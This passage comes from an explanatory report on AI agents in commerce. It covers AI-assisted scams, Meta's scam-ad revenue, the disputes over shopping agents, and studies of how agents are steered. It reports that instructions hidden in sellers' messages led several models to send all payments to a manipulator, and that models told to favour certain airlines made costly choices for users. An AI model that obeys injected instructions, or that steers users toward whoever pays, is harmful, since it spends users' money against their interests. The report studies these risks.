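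The FBI warned that these figures may be too low. A complaint can mention AI only if the victim noticed it, and someone who exchanged messages with a scammer cannot tell whether ChatGPT polished them. Other complaints may make the figures too high, for example if a fake investment firm only boasted about its AI trading system. The trend in losses doesn't show how much AI contributed either. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) shows that losses to investment scams rose by about $2 billion in 2024 and by about the same amount in 2025, but cryptocurrency, which makes stolen money hard to trace, also grew over that period. The 4% is the share in which someone recognised AI, and nobody has a good estimate of how much less people would have lost without it.

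### Accounts for hire and posts for pay

Fake accounts can also earn money without stealing from anyone. Doublespeed, an American start-up, sells advertisers the use of AI-generated influencers on social media. In 2025, a hacker gained control of more than 1,000 smartphones that the company used to run the influencers' accounts, as 404 Media reported in *Hack Reveals the a16z-Backed Phone Farm Flooding TikTok With AI Influencers* (2025). About 200 of the company's TikTok accounts were promoting products, mostly without disclosing that the posts were advertisements.

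An advertiser could buy an ordinary labelled ad instead, so it is partly paying Doublespeed to leave off the label. A viewer who thinks the influencer is a satisfied customer has no reason to discount the recommendation. The viewer is not Doublespeed's customer and usually does not know the company exists, so the value of that viewer's future business (V in the first section's inequality, m > dV + qF) is close to zero. If a platform bans an account, the company loses only the cost of replacing it.

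Platforms themselves sometimes pay for mass-produced posts. Facebook and X have run programmes that pay popular accounts according to the views or reactions their posts attract. *Where Facebook's AI Slop Comes From* (Koebler, 2024) traced many of Facebook's strange AI-generated pictures to people in countries such as India and Vietnam who made them to earn these bonuses. With invented numbers again, if a platform pays $100 per million views and a post costs one cent to generate, the post pays for itself after 100 views. Its maker doesn't need to know in advance what readers like and can find out by posting thousands of variations.

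In *How Spammers and Scammers Leverage AI-Generated Images on Facebook for Audience Growth*, DiResta and Goldstein (2024) studied 120 Facebook pages that had each posted at least 50 AI-generated images. One image got 40 million views and was among the 20 most viewed posts on Facebook in a three-month period. Many commenters did not seem to realise that the pictures were artificial. Some pages sent their audience to websites full of ads, and others sold products that did not exist. A page's owner can therefore build an audience with harmless pictures and later use it for fraud.

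These payments do not reward any particular opinion, and a post that makes people angry earns as much per view as one that makes them smile. In the training experiments by El and Zou described earlier, one of the two models invented more numbers as its posts became more popular, which suggests that an agent rewarded this way might also learn to make things up.

### How persuasive agents are, and why

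In the largest experiment on political persuasion, the British one by Hackenburg and colleagues mentioned earlier, a conversation with a model changed opinions 41% to 52% more than reading a 200-word message by the same model. At least a third of the effect remained a month later. Tailoring the argument to the person's background added less than one percentage point on average. The most effective instruction was to fill the argument with facts and evidence, which made models 27% more persuasive than just telling them to persuade. Under that instruction, the accurate share of GPT-4o's claims fell from 78% to 62%.

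*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) found something similar in real elections. Conversations with AI models moved American voters' views of the 2024 presidential candidates by up to about 4 points on a 100-point scale, and those of Canadian and Polish voters by about 10 points in later elections. The models were much less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using facts. In politics, an agent seems to persuade mainly because it can answer every objection with a relevant claim, whether or not it is true. By contrast, the volunteers in the week-long friendship experiment said they were drawn to the agent because it paid attention to them.

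People in both political experiments had agreed to talk to an AI, but a fake account first has to get a stranger's attention and pass for a person. Researchers at the University of Zurich tested this without asking anyone's permission. Their AI accounts posted more than 1,700 comments in a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, sometimes posing as a trauma counsellor or a rape survivor. In a draft, the researchers reported that these comments changed people's views three to six times as often as human comments did. They did not publish the study after the forum's moderators exposed it in April 2025 and users protested. Readers of that forum are unusually willing to reconsider, so the result is weak evidence of how a fake account would do in an ordinary political argument.

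### Campaigns that governments pay for

Getting attention is hard, even for state-backed campaigns. In October 2026, OpenAI said it had banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian influence campaigns, as The Record reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. The Iranian operators used ChatGPT to write social media comments, which appeared to draw little attention. They did better with seven invented journalists, whose names appeared on nearly 100 articles published or republished by about a dozen outlets. The Russian operators set up a front research centre in Latin America, staffed by locals who apparently did not know who they worked for, and used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents. Some of the claims spread far enough that officials had to deny them.

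The more successful efforts used the credibility and audiences of real publications and people. Writing the text was the cheap part, and cheaper text alone did not bring readers. It doesn't bring readers to companies that sell fake accounts either, and a company whose accounts nobody reads will eventually lose its clients. A government, however, can keep paying for a campaign that achieves almost nothing, because the officials who run it may have little reason to admit that it failed.

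### What Meta earns from scam advertising

Scammers can pay to reach people through ads. On Facebook, a scammer promoting a fake investment can choose an audience by age, interests or shopping habits, as any other advertiser can. Americans reported losing $2.1 billion in 2025 to scams that began on social media, about eight times as much as in 2020, according to the FTC. They reported losing more to scams that began on Facebook, which Meta owns, than on any other social media platform.

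The most detailed evidence of what platforms gain from scams is in the Reuters articles reprinted in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. In November 2025, Reuters reported on internal documents in which Meta projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. Meta estimated that it showed users 15 billion scam ads with clear signs of fraud every day and earned about $7 billion a year from them. It banned advertisers only when its software calculated at least a 95% chance of fraud, and it charged suspected fraudsters below that threshold more to win ad auctions.

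Meta replied that the documents gave a selective view. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads, but he declined to give a corrected figure. He said user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million scam ads in 2025. He also said tests of the higher charges had shown fewer scam reports and slightly lower revenue, which counts against the idea that Meta introduced them to make money.

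There is a reasonable case for a high threshold. If Meta banned every advertiser that its software rated at least 60% likely to be a fraud, and those ratings were accurate, four in ten of the advertisers rated at exactly 60% would be honest businesses. But the surcharge prices out scams that earn little per victim, while those that take people's life savings can probably still afford the ads.

The first section's inequality fits Meta's own calculations quite closely. In one document, Meta put its revenue from scam ads with "higher legal risk" at $3.5 billion every six months. In another, it treated fines as certain and expected penalties of up to $1 billion. So even with q equal to 1, qF was less than a sixth of one year's revenue from these ads. The term dV also had some effect. In 2022 Meta told staff to concentrate on scams that impersonated celebrities and big brands, which might drive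 away public figures and advertisers. Victims who were neither public figures nor advertisers had less influence on the outcome.

Meta also considered how much revenue it could afford to lose by fighting fraud. According to a document, the team that vets suspicious advertisers was not to take actions in the first half of 2025 that would cost more than 0.15% of total revenue, or about $135 million. Stone said the figure was a projection, not a hard limit. In China, a special team cut the share of advertising revenue that came from banned ads from 19% to 9% in the second half of 2024. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share was back up to about 16%. Stone said the team was always temporary and that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had not ordered its closure.

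Meta's own AI can help scammers write their ads. A Reuters reporter placed test ads that promised an impossible 10% weekly return. Meta's ad tool offered ten AI-generated variations, one of which opened with "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" The reporter declined them, but the original ads reached more than 20,000 people.

Meta now argues that fighting scams makes commercial sense and denies that it limits spending on the problem, according to Money.pl's Polish interview with a Meta executive, *Meta tłumaczy się ze scamu* (2026). The commercial argument may hold over several years, since most of Meta's revenue comes from honest advertisers who do not want to appear beside frauds. Meta's *Leading Tech Companies Join Global Law Enforcement in Major Crackdown* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company and 14 other technology companies joined police from ten countries in an operation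 against West African scam networks. Such an operation removes criminals without requiring Meta to turn away advertisers it is unsure about.

### Raising the scammer's costs

Punishment does little to deter scammers directly. Gressel and colleagues cite an estimate that police catch fewer than 0.05% of the people behind romance-investment scams. If each $2,000 theft carried that chance of a penalty, the penalty would have to exceed $4 million to make the theft unprofitable. Verification and payment controls instead raise the cost of each attempt or reduce what it brings in.

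Suppose verification forces the invented fraud ring, with its 10,000 conversations, to buy a false identity for $100 whenever a platform bans one of its accounts. If each account lasts for 100 conversations, this adds $1 to the cost of each conversation. Separately, suppose banks stop half of the victims' payments.

| Measure | Profit with human staff | Profit with an agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $19,500 |
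| Verification | −$10,000 | $9,500 |
| Banks stop half the payments | −$10,000 | $9,500 |
| Both | −$20,000 | −$500 |

Either payment controls or identity verification is enough to make the ring with human staff unprofitable, but it takes both to make the agent unprofitable. Payment controls alone would have to stop more than 97.5% of the money. Verification works better against an agent if platforms also ban accounts quickly, because an identity that lasts for 10,000 conversations adds only a cent to the cost of each one.

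Banks can sometimes recover money if the victim acts fast. In 2025 the FBI asked banks to freeze payments in 3,900 cases and saved $679 million of the $1.16 billion at stake. The money saved was about 3% of the losses reported to the FBI that year. Warnings can also help, because victims of romance-investment scams usually make several payments. The FBI contacted 3,780 people whom it believed to be victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud, and 78% had not realised they were being scammed. It estimates that the warnings saved them about $226 million.

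### Making platforms and banks pay

Verifying advertisers also costs platforms money. Reuters reported that Meta estimated that checking every advertiser would cost about $2 billion and could reduce its revenue by up to 4.8%. A 4.8% loss would be about $7.9 billion a year, based on 2024 revenue. Meta decided to verify all advertisers only where the law required it, although Google had already verified more than 90% of its advertisers. Meta spokesman Andy Stone called verification useful but "not a silver bullet", and said that verified advertisers now bring in 70% of Meta's revenue.

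Taiwan changed that calculation by threatening a fine of $180,000 for each unverified scam ad. Meta's staff worked out that the fines would exceed the company's profit in Taiwan, and Meta verified its advertisers there. Taiwan's government says investment scam ads fell by 96%, but it also introduced other measures, including its own AI system for finding scam ads, so verification doesn't account for the whole drop. In Meta's tests in Taiwan and Singapore, verification led to an immediate reduction of up to 29%.

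When Meta blocked an unverified advertiser in Taiwan, its software showed the same ads more often in the other countries the advertiser had selected. Meta recovered much of the lost revenue, and much of the harm moved to those countries, where people saw more scams. A country that acts alone can therefore protect its own residents while shifting some of the harm to people in other countries.

The European Union is large enough to make this harder. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had not done enough to assess and reduce the risk of scam ads on Facebook and Instagram (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). It criticised Meta for failing to detect fake accounts that post such ads in large numbers, often automatically, and named advertiser verification as a possible remedy. Meta can contest the findings, but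 if the Commission confirms them, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. Based on 2024 revenue, that would be at most about $9.9 billion, roughly ten times the penalties anticipated in Meta's documents.

Liability for losses would go further than a fine, because the cost would rise with every victim. If a platform earned $100 from the ads that reached someone but had to refund the $2,000 that person lost to a scam, the ads would lose money once the chance of such a loss exceeded 5%. The platform would then have good reason to turn the advertiser away even if it was far from certain of fraud. Meta calculated that liability for its users' losses in Europe and Britain could cost it as much as $9.3 billion, close to its highest estimate of the cost of verifying advertisers everywhere.

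Britain has applied this principle to banks since October 2024. They must refund up to £85,000 to most people whom scammers trick into making a bank transfer, and the sending and receiving banks split the cost. This gives the receiving bank a reason to refuse accounts to people who move money for criminals. The rule does not cover payments in cryptocurrency, so scammers can avoid it by persuading victims to pay that way.

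Critics of such rules argue that people will be less careful if someone else covers their losses, and that some will invent losses to claim a refund. If letting in a fraudulent advertiser costs a platform $2,000 and refusing an honest one costs it only $100, the platform will refuse many honest advertisers, especially new businesses with no track record.

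## Shopping agents and the shops that shut them out

In September 2026, Amazon blocked Meta's AI agent, Muse, from its store, and in November United Airlines banned AI agents from buying its tickets. Both companies said they were acting in customers' interests, but they also had money at stake, because a customer who sends an agent never sees the company's pages.

### How a shopping agent buys something

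Someone might ask an agent for the cheapest laptop under $1,000 with at least ten hours of battery life. The agent then works roughly as follows.

1. It turns the request into requirements that a laptop must meet (the price limit and the battery life) and preferences for choosing among those that do (the lowest price).
2. It searches for candidates. It can use a shop's website as a person would, or an interface that the shop has built for software.
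3. It compares the candidates, ideally after checking delivery charges and other details on each product's page.
4. It pays with a card or an account that the user has given it access to, sometimes after asking for approval.

The assistant in Comet, a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity, takes the first route. It takes screenshots of the page, sends them to Perplexity's servers and gets back instructions on where to go next (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). Comet runs on the user's computer and requests pages like any other browser, so the shop may not know that software is making the choices.

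Muse is a general assistant that also reads email, manages calendars and books restaurants. *Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade* (Herrera, 2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set it up by October, and that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has said shopping is its most common use. OpenAI's agents, called Dots, can browse, send email and buy things through accounts that the user connects. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Fortune, 2026) reports that OpenAI opened them to its $20-a-month subscribers on 2 December. Amazon introduced Rufus, an assistant that recommends products inside its store, in 2024, and in 2025 it began testing Buy for Me, which buys from other companies' websites for Amazon's customers.

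Most consumers use AI to discover products and track deals but still click "buy" themselves, according to Andrew Lipsman, a retail analyst quoted in Marketplace's *AI shopping agents are shifting the retail advertising landscape* (2026).

### How the agent's maker earns money

Subscriptions, commissions and advertising can pay for shopping agents, as they do for other agents. There is little public information on what Meta or OpenAI earns when Muse or a Dot buys something, or on whether any payment affects which products the agent puts first.

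The clearest precedent is Instant Checkout, which OpenAI added to ChatGPT in September 2025. In *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025), the company said that merchants would pay a small fee on each completed purchase and that the fee would not influence product results. It also said that when several merchants sold the same product, ChatGPT would consider whether each one offered Instant Checkout, along with price, quality and availability. Considering this is reasonable because buying inside the chat is convenient, but it also gave sellers who paid OpenAI a fee an advantage over sellers who did not.

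A commission can make a worse deal for the user more profitable for the agent's maker. In a hypothetical example, one shop sells a pair of headphones for $60 and pays no commission, while another sells the same pair for $64 and pays 8%. Sending the user to the second shop earns the maker $5.12 and costs the user an extra $4. The user gets the right headphones and may never learn of the $60 price. When Wu and colleagues asked models to favour certain airlines, the models made much more expensive choices than this one.

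In *The Coasean Singularity?*, an economic analysis of AI agents, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect the makers of these agents to have less pricing power than human agents do. Good estate agents are scarce and often take a percentage of the sale, whereas software can be copied for almost nothing. They think many AI agents may therefore be free and supported by advertising, or bundled with phones and delivery services. But if an agent does better work with more computing power, its price could rise with the size of the purchase.

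### What Amazon loses when an agent buys

Amazon earns $68.6 billion a year from advertising, nearly 10% of its revenue, and Marketplace points out that retailers make much bigger margins on ads than on goods. Many of these ads are sponsored listings that shoppers see while looking for what they want, and an agent could skip them all.

Suppose, again with made-up figures, that a shop makes $2 on a $50 kettle and another $1.50 from the sponsored listings that the shopper sees first. A regular customer who starts using an agent is worth $2 to the shop instead of $3.50. A new customer brought by the agent is worth $2 instead of nothing. The shop gains from admitting agents only if more than 43% of the agents' purchases (1.50/3.50) come from new customers. A little-known shop could easily pass that threshold. Amazon probably could not, because so many Americans already shop there.

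The agent's maker could also pay the shop to make up the difference. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in November that the company might let in outside agents that offered a "fair exchange of value". Herrera reports that Amazon and Meta have held several rounds of talks about readmitting Muse, and that search results and advertising are two major issues. Amazon also worries that agents will weaken its relationship with customers.

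Such a deal would give users access to more products, but it could also change whom the agent works for. If Meta paid $1.50 for each sale, it would have to recover the money from users or sellers. If Muse gave Amazon's sponsored products some prominence as part of the deal, its users would be shown ads again, perhaps without knowing it, and Amazon would become one of the "shadow principals" described in the first section.

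### The objections to Muse

Amazon's public reasons for blocking Muse, Meta's agent, are about openness and security. According to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026), Amazon says Meta never told it that Muse would use the store. It also says the agent does not identify itself and appears to capture and store customers' login details. Amazon further accuses Muse of scraping account data and bypassing personalisation, so that people see products that do not reflect their shopping history. Amazon asked Meta to remove it from Muse, and blocked the agent after Meta declined.

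Meta had already answered one of these points when it launched Muse. It said the agent can use passwords and payment methods but cannot see them, because they are kept in secure storage.

The demand that agents identify themselves is reasonable, because a shop that knows it is dealing with software can watch for mistakes and trace a fraudulent order. The complaint about personalisation is weaker, since customers who want recommendations based on past purchases can ask for them, and the pages that show those recommendations also carry ads. If security were the only problem, Amazon could publish requirements and admit any agent that met them. Ads and search results featured prominently in the talks, which suggests that money matters at least as much as security. Amazon also plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026).

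Amazon spokesperson Lara Hendrickson said that apps which buy from other businesses should respect those businesses' decisions about whether to take part, as food delivery apps do with restaurants. But in January 2026, independent retailers complained that Amazon's own Buy for Me feature had listed their products without asking them first. Amazon replied that the retailers could opt out.

### Amazon's suit against Perplexity

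Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over purchases that Perplexity's Comet assistant made on Amazon. In March 2026 a federal court in California issued a preliminary injunction barring the assistant from Amazon accounts while the case continued. Perplexity appealed and argued that Amazon was trying to stifle AI rivals. Amazon called the tool "a textbook violation" of federal and state law, according to Law360's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026).

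The appeal depended on the meaning of "access" in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. To win, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed its computers without authorisation, obtained information and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted the injunction. It reasoned that the assistant is a tool, not a person, and that it is the user who accesses Amazon's computers with the assistant's help. Perplexity's servers only receive screenshots and send back instructions. Amazon's claim under California's computer crime law failed for the same reason.

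The judges also worried that Amazon's reading would expose ordinary users to criminal charges for using an agent. They found that an injunction would "impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). Amazon asked the full court to reconsider and called the tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the decision in place on 10 September.

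That is the latest ruling, but the case is not over. The decision covers one legal term and one way of building an agent. It does not cover an agent that runs on its maker's servers and opens Amazon's pages from there. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, notes that the judges expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws. According to a footnote, Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

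In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman compares the case to Ticketmaster's successful 2007 suit against RMG, whose software helped brokers buy up tickets. If Ticketmaster could win against a software maker, Amazon might still beat Perplexity on other legal grounds. Goldman also warns that if more websites used terms of service to restrict access, people could face serious legal trouble for not checking each site's rules.

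Amazon has since moved towards contract law. On 21 September it filed an amended complaint that accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon also shows Muse's users a message saying that an unauthorised agent violates conditions "to which our customers have agreed".

### United's ban and Walmart's terms

United also banned agents by contract. On 11 November it changed its contract of carriage, the terms every passenger accepts, to forbid using AI agents to make, change or service a ticket or to buy anything else from the airline. *United bans AI agents from bookings as Brussels targets paid AI picks* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the ban covers AI browsers, assistants built into consumer platforms and assistants that work through travel agencies' tools. It applies even if the passenger supervises or approves what the agent does.

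United can cancel an agent's booking without notice. It can also invalidate tickets, ban the passenger, delete their miles, or end their elite status or loyalty scheme membership. Agents may still search for fares and show prices, as long as the customer completes the purchase.

United gave privacy, unintended purchases and regulation as its reasons for the ban. Its chief executive, Scott Kirby, reportedly also wanted to avoid "another middleman". Unintended purchases are a real risk, but they don't explain why United also bans purchases that the passenger has approved. If an agent books a non-refundable flight for the wrong day, the passenger will want a refund, and the airline, the passenger and the agent's maker may each blame another. Requiring approval would deal with most mistakes and still let the agent fill in the forms.

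The middleman explanation fits the rule better. An agent that only displays fares sends the customer to United's own checkout, where United can sell a better seat or an upgrade. An agent that completes the purchase can decline those offers, and if enough passengers relied on it, its maker could demand a commission. United's wish to avoid paying commissions isn't necessarily bad for passengers, since airlines tend to pass them on in fares.

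All of these penalties fall on the passenger. The Ninth Circuit treated the user as the one who acts, and United's contract does the same, so a passenger could lose years of miles because of a feature that a technology company advertised. Rijo also finds that the contract leaves key terms undefined, gives no way of detecting an agent and makes no exception for partners. He contrasts this with Walmart, which published terms for agents on 21 October. With published terms, an agent's maker can at least design it to follow a shop's rules, and customers don't have to guess what the shop will tolerate.

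### Agents that users bring and agents that shops supply

Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents that users bring to a shop, such as Muse and Comet, from agents that the shop supplies, such as Rufus. They call the second kind "bowling-shoe" agents, after the shoes that bowling alleys lend to customers.

| | Agent the user brings | Agent the shop supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Compares other shops | Yes | Usually not |
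| Access to the shop's data and tools | Whatever the shop allows | Full |
| Effort and cost for the user | Set-up, and perhaps a subscription | Very little |
| Main risk for the user | The shop slows it down or blocks it | It favours the shop's preferred products |

When users bring their own agents, a shop saves some computing costs and perhaps avoids some liability. But it learns less about its customers, has fewer chances to steer them, and finds it harder to keep them, because the agent carries their preferences to the next shop. These losses give a shop that supplies its own agent a reason to shut out the others. Users may then give up on an agent that can't enter the shops they use most, even if it shops just as well.

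Shahidi and colleagues expect agents that users bring themselves to be better aligned with those users. That depends on who made the agent. Few people will build their own, and Meta, which makes Muse, earns most of its money from advertisers. Meta has no stake in Amazon's sponsored listings, but it could still profit from steering a user to one of its own advertisers.

### How buyers could gain

The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that the costs of using markets, such as finding prices, bargaining and checking that the other side delivers, explain much about how firms are organised. *The Coasean Singularity?* takes its title from the idea that agents could make many of these costs very small.

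A made-up example shows how much cheaper search might save. Prices for the same kettle are spread evenly between $40 and $60. If a shopper checks n shops at random, the lowest price they find will average

40 + 20 / (n + 1) dollars.

Checking another shop helps less each time, so it makes sense to stop when the expected saving falls below the cost of checking.

| | Cost of checking a shop | Shops worth checking | Average price paid | Total with checking |
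|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | $2.00 of their time | 2 | $46.67 | $50.67 |
| Agent | $0.01 | 44 | $40.44 | $40.88 |

The agent saves its user almost $10. If only four shops let it in, the average price rises to $44, so shops that block the agent hurt even people who never intended to buy from them. Agents might also change prices. A shop that charged $60 would sell very little if most customers sent agents, so it would have to cut its price or offer something better.

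Shahidi and colleagues think the case for agents is strongest in markets where firms profit from customers' mistakes. For example, many people choose phone contracts that don't suit their usage, and an agent could calculate which contract would be cheapest for them. Sellers would also learn more clearly what people want, which would give them more reason to improve products than to promote them. Agents could make bargaining more common too. Most people don't think it's worth haggling for three hours over a holiday flat, but an agent could start months early and negotiate with dozens of owners at once.

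These gains depend on several conditions.

- Shops must let agents in and show them real prices.
- The agent must know what its user wants. This is easier when selling a house, where price and speed matter most, than when buying one, where dozens of things might matter.
- Its maker must not earn more by steering the user.
- The agent must resist ads, page layouts and sales tricks.
- Sellers must not cancel out the gains by hiding charges or by using what agents reveal to charge each customer as much as possible.
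- Agents must not overload the market, as happens when AI makes job applications so easy that employers cannot read them all.

Shahidi and colleagues raise most of these problems themselves and treat the overall effect on welfare as an open question. (One of them, Andrey Fradkin, works for Amazon, though the paper does not represent the company's views.) They also note that many economists expected the internet to eliminate price differences between shops, but it did not. When products differ, easier search can even raise prices, because buyers who find exactly what they want have less reason to settle for a cheaper substitute. When agents bargain, the gains may go to whoever can pay for the better agent. In Project Deal, people with the weaker agent got worse prices and mostly did not notice.

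### Sellers start writing for software

Sellers are already adapting to agents. Kawin Ethayarajh and Giulio Frey studied more than six million listings on Etsy, a marketplace for handmade and vintage goods, from before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Etsy gets a large share of its referral traffic from ChatGPT, according to *The Quiet Rewrite*, Chicago Booth's summary of the research. Etsy was the first platform to let people buy its products inside ChatGPT.

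Ethayarajh and Frey looked for "mecha-nudges", changes in how a seller presents a product that influence AI agents without making the choice harder for people. They measured, in bits, how much usable information each listing gave a language model, meaning how much the text helped to predict whether the model would select the product. One bit is enough to settle a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely.

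Information usable by AI models rose by 0.143 bits after ChatGPT's release, more than 40% of the largest increase possible. It jumped after the launch, dipped, and jumped again in 2024 when ChatGPT became able to search live listings. Models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba gave very similar results. Information usable by people fell slightly, but not by a statistically significant amount. Words such as "junk" and "scarce" made the models' choices more predictable, while "cheery" and "sincere" made them less predictable.

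The study does not establish why sellers changed their listings. Some may have written for agents on purpose, and others may have copied successful sellers. Many probably also began writing listings with ChatGPT, which could make the text easier for similar models to use even if the sellers had no plan to influence them. Listings for art and collectibles showed almost no change. Chicago Booth interprets this as restraint by sellers whose customers dislike AI. The ChatGPT explanation fits equally well, since those sellers would also avoid using AI to write their listings.

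Making listings clearer for agents may simply make them better, but buyers have a problem if a seller can win an agent's choice by changing the words and not the product. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues tested this in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025). They built an imitation shop where AI models chose products, and randomly varied each product's position, price, rating, number of reviews and labels so that they could attribute differences in what the models bought to those changes. When another AI model made small edits to a product's description to appeal to these buyers, the product sometimes gained a substantial share of sales.

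All the models favoured products in the top row of the page, but the column they favoured varied. Prices and ratings influenced them in the same direction as they influence people, though the strength of the effect differed widely between models. The models were less likely to choose a product labelled as sponsored and more likely to choose one that carried the shop's own endorsement. A shop that loses advertising income from agents could therefore sell endorsements instead, unless the law required it to disclose who had paid.

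### Agents that take the first offer

In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft Research simulated a market in which agents for 100 customers searched for restaurants and home repairs, exchanged messages with agents for 300 businesses, and placed orders. The leading models came close to the best possible result when the search tool gave them ideal matches, but did much worse with more realistic searches.

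All the models also tended to accept the first offer they received, so replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times as much advantage as making a better offer. This undermines the argument for easy search, because an agent that could compare 44 offers with almost no effort gains nothing from that ability if it stops at the first. This tendency would also give businesses a reason to spend money on replying slightly sooner, as trading bots do, instead of on better food or repairs.

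The researchers also had some businesses try to manipulate the customers' agents, for example with fake credentials, false claims of popularity, or instructions hidden in their messages. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted all of these. The hidden instructions led GPT-4o and two smaller models to send all their payments to the manipulator.

### When the shop wants to sell something else

Businesses that hide instructions in their messages are attacking the agent, but most shops steer customers by legal means, such as promoting sponsored products or adding charges late in the purchase. In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) tested agents against this kind of steering. They built nine imitation marketplaces, including a general shop, a hotel-style booking site and a food delivery service, and gave the agents 52 shopping tasks with about 70 products each. In every task, exactly one product met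 all the requirements and was best on every preference.

Each marketplace had two versions with the same products, prices and facts. One presented them neutrally. The other used eight common ways of steering customers:

- placing sponsored products prominently
- ranking the shop's preferred products higher
- drip pricing, which reveals necessary charges only later in the purchase
- advertising discounts and reference prices
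- preselecting extras or bundles
- suggesting that a product is scarce or popular
- displaying ratings and badges that make some products seem more trustworthy
- making some choices take more effort

The researchers chose the favoured products at random but always excluded the best one. Across five families of models, the share of perfect purchases fell from 78.6% in the neutral version to 17.3% in the steering version, a loss of 61.3 percentage points. For the most robust model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a low reasoning setting, the share fell from 91.0% to 53.8%.

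They then switched on one method at a time in the general shop, with the same model.

| Methods in use | Perfect purchases |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Sponsored placement only | 63.3% |
| Preferential ranking only | 75.0% |
| Drip pricing only | 83.3% |
| Any one of the other five | 90% to 98.3% |
| All eight | 51.7% |

Sponsored placement did the most damage, even though Allouah and colleagues found that models avoid sponsored labels. The two results are compatible because Allouah and colleagues varied the label and the position separately, whereas a sponsored product in *CAVEAT* also moved to a more prominent place, which may have helped it more than the label hurt it. In another test, Li and colleagues moved an inferior product to a sponsored slot near the top of the results. Agents had already looked at it in 45 of 60 runs before the move, but never bought it. After the move, they looked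 at it in every run and bought it in 48.

The results are strong evidence that such nudges readily influence the models tested, although Shahidi and colleagues had expected rational agents to be hard to influence. Stronger models did better, and GPT-5.6 Sol raised its score in the general shop from 51.7% to 90.0% when it had more time to reason. But when the researchers expanded the catalogue to 2,112 products on 88 pages of results, the same model on its high setting made the perfect purchase in 90% of neutral runs and in none of the 50 steered ones. In each steered run, it stopped on the first page and bought a product that met the requirements but wasn't the best.

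Li and colleagues found two weaknesses besides stopping too early. First, agents invented priorities. When a request gave two equally important preferences, GPT-5.6 Sol usually bought whichever of the products it had looked at was best on the preference mentioned first. Swapping the order changed the choice. Second, agents bought before settling important facts. With only drip pricing switched on, a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Terra, bought the product with the delayed charge in 35 of 60 runs.

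The experiment is a stress test and doesn't measure how often agents fail in real shops. Real shops sometimes promote the best product, but the shops in the experiment never did. The main score also counts choosing a slightly inferior laptop as a complete failure. Li and colleagues had no human shoppers for comparison, so agents may still choose better than people, few of whom would read 88 pages of results either.

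### Better defences cost more to run

Li and colleagues tried to fix these weaknesses with a software layer around the model. Before the agent starts browsing, it has to write down the user's requirements and only the priorities the user stated. It also gets a tool to check whether it has searched enough before buying and whether any missing fact could change its choice. The software has no special information about the shop or the correct answer.

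| Test | No defence | Instructions only | Software layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra, general shop | 11.7% | 30.0% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 2,112 products | 0% | 13.3% | 80.0% |

Just telling the agent to search widely and check its decision helped much less, even though it made the agent work almost as long. In the large catalogue, the agent scored 66.7% with only the checking tool and 6.7% with only the written requirements. The layer did little for Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller open model, which scored only 4.2% with it. Training that model on examples of the procedure raised its score to 22.9%. So a user who runs a private agent on their own computer would still get much worse protection than one who uses a leading company's model.

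The layer also made purchases take 2.6 times as long and more than twice as many steps. Shops can slow agents further by limiting how fast a visitor may open pages, as the imitation marketplaces did. If the agent is free or has a flat price, its maker pays for all the extra work, while the user sees only a laptop that meets the requirements and can't tell that a better one was on page 40.

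## Legal rules on whom an agent must serve

In the headphones example from the last section, one shop charges $60 and pays the agent's maker nothing, while another charges $64 for the same pair and pays the maker an 8% commission, or $5.12. A law could make the maker disclose the commission, could ban certain ways of influencing the user, or could impose a duty of loyalty, which is a legal duty to act in the user's best interest.

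| Rule | What the agent has to do | Can it still buy the $64 pair? |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Tell the user that the shop pays its maker | Yes, if the user goes ahead |
| Ban on deceptive conduct | Avoid tricks, such as claiming that the $60 pair has sold out | Yes, if it does so without deceiving the user |
| Duty of loyalty | Look for the best deal, whoever pays | Only if that is better for the user |

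### The Digital Fairness Act is still a proposal

The European Commission's proposed *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), published on 11 November, would combine disclosure requirements with bans. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, have yet to negotiate it and could change or reject any part.

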